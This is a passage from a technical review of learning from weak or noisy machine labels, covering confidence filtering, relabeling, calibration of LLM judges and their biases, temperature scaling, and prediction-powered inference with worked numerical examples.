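Like confidence weights, a filter shifts training towards easy examples. In the mathematics experiment with the 1.7-billion-parameter teacher, the easiest problems made up 12% of the pool but 57% of the trusted set, while the two hardest groups fell from 67% to 12%. An automatic checker accepted as correct only about one in six of the labels that the filter kept for hard problems.

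Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, found the same pattern on MATH. They sampled ten answers to each problem from the teacher and kept the problems on which enough answers agreed. As they raised the required agreement, the average difficulty of the kept problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-point scale. Less common topics also made up a smaller share, and counting and probability fell from 10.8% of the problems to 4.3%. Label accuracy kept rising, but student accuracy rose at first and then fell.

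The fall could come from losing hard problems or from having fewer problems. The AIME results distinguish these explanations better, because every method used the same number of training problems. Students trained mostly on easy problems came within a point of students trained on true labels, even though the test was much harder than the training set. The students had probably already learned much of the necessary mathematics, so training on easy problems may have been enough to get them to use it.

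Hard examples can be much more valuable than easy ones when a student has to learn something new. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) compared the two for teaching a translation model to use specified terms. With the same amount of data and the same quality checks, accuracy was 78.7% with only easy examples and 89.9% with only hard ones. A set with one quarter hard examples gave 71% of that gain. These labels were clean, so the result shows how much a filter can lose by removing hard examples, but not whether a weak teacher's labels on them are worth keeping.

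Theory suggests that a student can learn harder material from a weak teacher's trusted labels if the filter keeps some difficult examples. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) analyzes a setting in which some examples contain only an easy clue to the answer, some only a hard clue, and some both. The weak teacher learns only the easy clue, but it labels the examples with both clues correctly, and the student can learn the hard clue from them. If the filter keeps only the simplest examples, the student loses this way of learning the hard clue.

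One way to look for such cases is to filter problems based on both the student and the teacher. *SwS* (2025) dropped problems where the two consistently disagreed and kept those where the teacher was reliable but the student struggled. The student improved further, although it was already generally stronger than its teacher.

### Relabeling instead of discarding

Once a student outperforms its teacher, it can label the questions that the filter removed. Shi and colleagues trained a student on the teacher's consistent answers, had the student answer the discarded questions, and kept the student's consistent answers. They then retrained the original model on both sets of answers.

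| Accuracy (%) | All weak labels | Filtered labels | Filtered and relabeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 75.2 | 80.3 | 81.5 |
| Deepseek 67B, GSM8K | 62.4 | 71.1 | 72.9 |
| Deepseek 67B, MATH | 16.8 | 21.2 | 21.8 |

Filtering produced most of the gain, and relabeling added between 0.6 and 1.8 points. On MATH, with 500 test problems, 0.6 points is only three more correct answers. The table shows results at the best cutoffs, so a user who had to choose a cutoff in advance might gain less.

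Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, kept every question from the start. Their student learns from another labeled dataset to predict whether it can answer a question. If that probability is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise the target is

0.9 × teacher's label + 0.1 × weighted average of the labels on similar questions

A 14-billion-parameter student trained on plain weak labels from a 1.8-billion-parameter teacher scored 81.4% on CosmosQA, a reading test. The new method raised this to 83.9%, while the auxiliary confidence loss, which mixes the student's predictions into every target, gave 81.3%. Removing the rule for choosing between student and teacher lowered the new method's accuracy by 2.5 points, and removing the averaging over similar questions lowered it by 0.7 points.

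## What if the labeler is confidently wrong?

Most methods for weighting or selecting labels assume that confident labels are more often right. Suppose a labeler answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions. On 800 of them it is right 80% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.8. The other 200 share a feature that misleads it, such as a wrong answer written in a more polished style. On these it is right only 30% of the time but reports a confidence of 0.95.

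| Method | Total weight | Share of weight on wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Every label counts equally | 1,000 | 30% |
| Weight of 2(C − 0.5) | 660 | 33.6% |
| Keep only labels with C above 0.9 | 200 | 70% |

The weights are 0.6 for the larger group and 0.9 for the smaller one, so the 300 wrong labels have a total weight of 160 × 0.6 + 140 × 0.9 = 222. Using confidence makes the training data worse, and stricter use makes it much worse.

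Soft targets have the same problem. Giving every label a confidence of 0.70, the true average accuracy, produces a squared error of 0.04, compared with 0.085 for the reported confidences. If the model treats the 200 misleading examples alike, its average target for the correct answer is 0.32 with the reported confidences and 0.42 with the global value. Both are below 0.5, so the model learns the wrong answer either way, but less confidently with the global value.

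The 160 errors in the larger group may be random, in which case they largely cancel out across similar examples. The 140 errors in the smaller group are systematic. They share a cause and push the model toward the same wrong answer, so more data only makes the model more confident in it.

### How well calibrated are model judges?

In the example, the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) is 13 percentage points, all of it from the smaller group. Many real judges have larger calibration errors.

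*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on JudgeBench, 350 pairs in which one answer is correct and the other is subtly wrong. It measured confidence by asking the judge to state it, by counting ten repeated votes, and by reading the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B". GPT-4o's calibration errors were 39, 47 and 45 points respectively. Stronger judges were better calibrated, and with stated confidence the errors ranged from 12 points for Qwen3-235B to 74 for Mistral-Nemo. However, Mistral-Nemo's accuracy was only 20% on a choice between two answers, so the scoring probably counted ties or inconsistent verdicts as wrong, which would inflate the calibration errors.

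In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) compared stated confidence and repeated votes with a probe, a linear model trained on pairs with known answers or human preferences. Much like a trust function, the probe predicts whether a judge's verdict is right, using the judge's internal activations.

| Calibration error (points) | Llama 70B, JudgeBench | Qwen 32B, JudgeBench | Llama 70B, human preferences | Qwen 32B, human preferences | Llama 70B, RewardBench | Qwen 32B, RewardBench |
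|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 14.5 | 10.7 | 12.1 | 19.4 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Majority vote | 22.4 | 19.8 | 22.3 | 6.5 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Probe | 7.7 | 5.9 | 4.7 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 10.6 |

On JudgeBench, vote shares were too high for Llama and too low for Qwen, so no single correction would fit both. The probe did best on the hard pairs, but its confidence estimates were too low on RewardBench, where the judges were usually right. Stated confidence did well there partly because a judge that always states high confidence looks calibrated on easy questions.

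Newer judges are not clearly better calibrated. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked ten models whether texts were faithful to their sources. With a standard prompt, the average calibration error of stated confidence was 11.3 points for the five older models and 11.0 for the five newer ones. A longer prompt lowered these averages to 6.7 and 7.9. Nearly all of the improvement came from telling the judge that it had been overconfident, which is a kind of global correction.

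*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is badly calibrated, or the reverse. Token probabilities are also becoming harder to get. According to Hsiao, Claude models have never provided them, Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and recent GPT models provide them only in some configurations.

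Repeated votes add little when a judge keeps making the same mistake. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries of Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 within juries of MiniMax models. Ten votes are worth about 1.05 independent votes at a correlation of 0.95, and about 1.4 at 0.7.

### Which errors come with high confidence?

A filter with a cutoff of 0.9 keeps every wrong label with confidence above 0.9. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured how many errors such a filter would keep for several judges in *JEV-as-a-Judge*. One was Jev, a typed decision model that returns a probability for each allowed answer and writes no text.

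| Share of errors with confidence of 0.9 or more | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 21% | 12% |
| GPT-6 | 41% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 68% |

GPT-6's confidence was still informative. It was wrong on 7.5% of all RewardBench pairs but on only 3.5% of those where its confidence was at least 0.9. The danger is that some kinds of error are concentrated among the confident labels, and a benchmark-wide average can hide them.

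Some verdicts depend on which response comes first. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) measured how many more verdicts changed when they swapped the responses than when they repeated the same prompt. The difference was 37 and 21 per 100 for two judges from 2024, but at most 6 for five language models from 2026. For typed decision models, it was up to 24.

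Position errors often come with low confidence. When Li and colleagues swapped the responses, Jev reversed its verdict on 95 of 1,850 pairs, and its confidence was 0.9 or more on only three of those 95. But *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found that open models judging relevance were often confident in both orders. Their confidence exceeded 0.95 both times on about 75% of the pairs where the order changed the verdict. Gemma's average confidence was 0.979 when it was right and 0.964 when it was wrong, so weighting by confidence would have changed almost nothing. Averaging the probabilities from both orders, as Harrison Lee's RLAIF study did, removes position bias however confident the labeler is.

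**Length and style.** Length bias has changed direction. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers in Lukassen and colleagues' tests, while all five 2026 language models penalized a better answer for padding. A correction fitted to an old judge could therefore make a new judge's bias worse. Polished writing can also mislead a confident judge. Among the verdicts Jev gave with a confidence of at least 0.9, 1.5% were wrong when the better answer was more elaborate, compared with 7.9% when the worse answer was more elaborate.

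In most of Lukassen and colleagues' tests, irrelevant cues mainly affected close calls. They changed 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6, against 3% of those above 0.9. Emotional rewrites and citations added to the better answer changed even confident verdicts. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The rewrites may also have made the answers less clear, and the citations were invented, so some of these changes may have been justified.

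Judges often favor their own answers, but much of this self-preference seems to come from difficult questions. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of measured self-preference reflects the judge's uncertainty on such questions. A fair test therefore needs a baseline. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares how often a judge picks its own wrong answer with how often it picks a similarly wrong answer from another model. If uncertainty causes most of the errors, a well-calibrated confidence score should catch many of them.

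Sometimes a judge is confident about a task it cannot do. Li and colleagues asked three judges whether general prose responses contained hallucinations, without giving them reference text. Jev, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 agreed with 54%, 54% and 56% of the human labels, but their average confidence was 0.91, 0.94 and 0.96.

Good average calibration doesn't rule out a strong bias. Perplexity Decider, another typed decision model, had one of the lowest calibration errors on Lukassen and colleagues' preference pairs, at 7 points. Yet telling it that most people preferred the worse answer changed 26 more verdicts per 100 than chance would. A second judge may not catch confident errors. Lukassen and colleagues cite a study of rubric grading in which other language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in about 96% of their verdicts on its most confident errors.

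### Temperature scaling and calibration by group

Recalibration uses trusted labels to turn a labeler's confidence into a better estimate of its accuracy. Temperature scaling does this with one global parameter, T. For a choice between two answers, the new confidence C′ satisfies

log[C′/(1 − C′)] = log[C/(1 − C)] / T

A temperature T above 1 moves every confidence toward 0.5, and a T below 1 moves it away. For example, T = 2 turns 0.95 into 0.81 and 0.8 into 0.67. Raising T can correct a labeler that is too confident throughout, but it doesn't change the order of the scores.

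In the example with 1,000 labels, the T that best fits the data is about 3.7. It lowers the confidences of 0.95 and 0.8 to 0.69 and 0.59, although the true accuracies are 0.3 and 0.8, respectively. The average confidence is now closer to the average accuracy, but the weights are worse. A label in the smaller group now has twice the weight of one in the larger group, up from 1.5 times. Wrong labels account for 36.9% of the total weight, up from 33.6%.

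A more flexible curve doesn't help if it must preserve the order of the confidence scores. Isotonic regression, which can fit any non-decreasing curve, would give all 1,000 labels a confidence of 0.70, the same as global weighting.

Group calibration replaces each group's confidence with its measured accuracy. If accuracy is 0.8 on a group of 800 labels and 0.3 on a group of 200, a method could drop the smaller group, leaving 800 labels with 20% wrong. Since there are only two possible answers, it could instead reverse the 200 labels, leaving 1,000 labels with 22% wrong. Even 25 trusted labels from the smaller group would give an estimate of its accuracy with a standard error of about 9 percentage points, which is small enough to show that a confidence of 0.95 is too high.

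The groups have to match the cause of the errors. Grouping by confidence works here only because every label with a confidence of 0.95 is misleading. Suppose another 300 labels also had that confidence but were right 95% of the time. Accuracy at that confidence would then be 69%, and only grouping by the misleading feature, such as the style of the answer, would separate the good labels from the bad.

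Small groups also bring back the variance problem. Li and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each of three tasks, on only about 30 to 65 examples each. The best values were 0.65 for RewardBench, 2.15 for JudgeBench and 4.45 for HaluEval, a test of whether evidence supports an answer. On new examples, scaling improved the log loss on HaluEval from 0.50 to 0.30 but made it slightly worse on the other two. Shrinking each group's estimate toward the overall one would reduce this risk.

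### Prediction-powered inference

A small human-labeled sample can also correct the labels' average effect, without showing which labels are wrong. In prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and others introduced in 2023, people label n examples and a model labels those same examples and N others. To estimate an average, such as how often people prefer a new model's replies,

estimate = H + λ × (M_N − M_n)

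H is the average human label and M_n is the average machine label on the n examples that people checked. M_N is the average machine label on the other N examples. With λ = 1, the estimate is M_N plus the measured difference between human and machine labels, H − M_n. With λ = 0, the estimate ignores the machine labels.

M_N and M_n have the same expected value, so the term in parentheses averages zero. The estimate therefore stays unbiased for any λ, however biased the labeler is (*PPI++*, 2023). A poor choice of λ only makes the estimate less precise.

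Suppose a judge prefers the new model on 70% of 10,000 prompts. People label 200 other prompts and prefer the new model on 58% of them, while the judge prefers it on 68% of the same 200. On 50% of the 200, the people and the judge both prefer it.

| Method | Estimated win rate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine labels only | 70% | 0.5, plus a bias of about 10 |
| Human labels only (λ = 0) | 58% | 3.5 |
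| λ = 0.48 | 59% | 3.1 |
| λ = 1 | 60% | 3.6 |

The machine labels alone give a precise answer that is probably wrong by about 10 points. Full correction fixes the bias but is slightly less precise than ignoring the judge, because the judge and the human labelers disagree on 26% of the prompts. The best λ is

λ = covariance of human and machine labels / [(1 + n/N) × variance of machine labels]

Here it is 0.106 / (1.02 × 0.218) = 0.48, and the 200 human labels become as useful as about 250.

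### One λ per group

A single λ is a compromise if the judge is better on some kinds of example than on others. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, divide the data into groups, compute the estimate with a separate λ in each, and average the results in proportion to group size:

estimate = sum over groups of [group's share × (H + λ × (M_N − M_n))]

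If "yes" and "no" are equally common and N is large, the best λ for a group is 2A − 1, where A is the labeler's accuracy on that group. This is Afzali and colleagues' multiplier, 2C − 1, with measured accuracy replacing stated confidence. In the example with 1,000 labels, the best values are 0.6 for the larger group and −0.4 for the smaller one, where the labeler is usually wrong. The best shared value is 0.4. If people check the same share of each group, 100 human labels are worth 119 with the shared λ and 147 with separate ones.

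Fisch and colleagues formed ten groups from the judge's scores. In a test on multilingual summaries, 300 human ratings gave about the same precision as 600 ratings without machine labels. Part of that gain came from using the judge's confidence to identify groups where it seemed less reliable, then asking people to check more examples there. Poorly calibrated confidence could waste human effort, but the guarantee would still hold for large samples.

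### From estimating an average to training a model

In training, losses replace the averages:

loss = human-label loss + λ × (machine-label loss on N examples − machine-label loss on n examples)

This loss is also unbiased, but unbiasedness guarantees less for a model than for a single average because training takes thousands of steps, each based on a noisy gradient.

*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) applies such a correction to preference pairs for image generation. The correction is zero when the human and machine labels agree on a pair, and pushes strongly toward the human label when they disagree. If people have labeled 5% of the pairs, a correction on one of them counts 20 times as much as a machine label on another pair. The effective target can then be far above 1, as with the backward-corrected loss in noisy-label learning, so there is a similar risk of memorization.

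Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, showed that the unbiased correction has another limit. Let S be the part of the variance in the human-label gradients that the machine labels can't predict. The variance of the corrected gradient never falls below S/n, however many machine labels there are. They therefore accept some bias, giving the human correction a weight a. With unlimited machine labels, the best value is

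a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the size of the bias that machine labels cause in the gradient. This is the shrinkage formula again. If B² is 0.01 and S is 1, the best a is 0.33 with 50 human labels and 0.91 with 1,000.

One experiment tested the effect of confidently wrong labels by training a reward model on about 80,000 preference pairs, 5% of them with human labels. The machine labels came from smaller reward models whose mistakes were concentrated on certain styles of response, such as long or heavily formatted ones. As a control, one labeler had a randomly initialized last layer.

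| Test accuracy (%), by labeler's agreement with people | 82% | 74% | 66% | 50% (random) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 66 | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| Human and machine labels pooled | 71 | 68 | 64 | 55 |
| Unbiased correction, λ tuned during training | 72 | 71 | 70 | 66 |
| ABC-Align | 76 | 78 | 73 | 71 |

Pooling lost 2 points with a labeler that was right 66% of the time, which is better than chance. The unbiased correction never did worse than human labels alone. This is good evidence that a few thousand human labels can make a biased labeler safe to use.

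ABC-Align's lead is harder to interpret, because the method gained 5 points from labels that agreed with people only half the time and did better with the 74% labeler than with the 82% one. Better information from the labels can't easily explain either result, so some of the gain may come from another effect on training, such as regularization.

Frankel and colleagues also compared fixed weights with weights updated from each batch under 10% random flips, where accuracy was lower overall. The best fixed λ reached about 67%, compared with 64% for a λ tuned during training. ABC-Align reached about 69% with its best fixed weights and 68% with updated ones. Finding the best fixed weights required searching many values, but updating them during training did not improve accuracy.

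Full DPO training of a 3-billion-parameter model, also with 10% random flips and 5% human labels, gave an accuracy of 64% with human labels only, 67% with pooling, 69% with the unbiased correction and 72% with ABC-Align. The correction therefore works for more than simple averages, but the test with realistic bias covered only a reward model's last layer.

### How each level fails

| Errors | Global value | Batch value | Per-example value |
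|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | Works if the noise rate is right and the loss corrects for it | Same, with more sampling noise | Helps once the model can recognize labels that don't fit |
| Class-specific errors | Misses the pattern; separate rates for each class can correct it | Misses it unless batches are sorted by class | Can miss confusions that the model has also learned |
| Errors on hard examples | Trusts hard examples too much and easy ones too little | Same, unless batches are sorted by difficulty | Works best if calibrated, but favors easy examples |
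| Confident systematic bias | Weakens wrong labels but doesn't correct them | Can trust them more as the model's confidence rises | Gives wrong labels extra weight |

A practitioner can detect most of these failures by having people check a few hundred labels. If labels are flipped at random, error rates will be similar in every class and at every level of difficulty. If a global rate is too high or too low, the trained model's probabilities won't match human labels on new examples. A model that is memorizing wrong labels will agree with more of its training labels than are correct, while its accuracy on human-labeled examples falls.

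A table of machine labels against human labels shows which classes the labeler confuses, even when its average error is low. The human-labeled examples should cover every class, because a random sample may contain few examples of the rare ones.

If the labeler makes its errors on hard examples, its accuracy rises with its confidence. A global value then leaves the model overconfident on the hardest examples. Per-example weights can fail in the opposite way, improving accuracy on easy test examples while lowering it on hard ones, which is visible when the two accuracies are reported separately. Changing the batch size or reshuffling the data is the easiest way to find problems with per-batch values. If the results change substantially, the batch statistics are probably responding to how the data was grouped.

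Detecting confident bias requires checking the labels with the highest confidence. In the opening example, checking 30 labels with a confidence of 0.95 would find about 21 errors, instead of the one or two expected if the confidence were accurate. A random sample of 30 from all the labels would include only about six from that group. If the misleading examples made up 1% of the data instead of 20%, 100 random checks would include only about one of them.

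A practitioner can test a labeler without human labels by swapping the order of two responses, padding one or changing its tone, and counting how many verdicts change. Lukassen and colleagues recommend testing each cue on the better response as well as the worse one. When they added invented citations to the worse response, the typical decision model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81%, which looked like an improvement, but accuracy fell to 41% when they added the same kind of citation to the better response.

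The human labels also need checking. Li and colleagues re-examined 26 HaluEval answers where both Jev and GPT-6 disagreed with the supplied label, and in 24 the evidence contradicted or failed to support that label. Using the original labels to correct the judges would have led them to reproduce errors in the benchmark.
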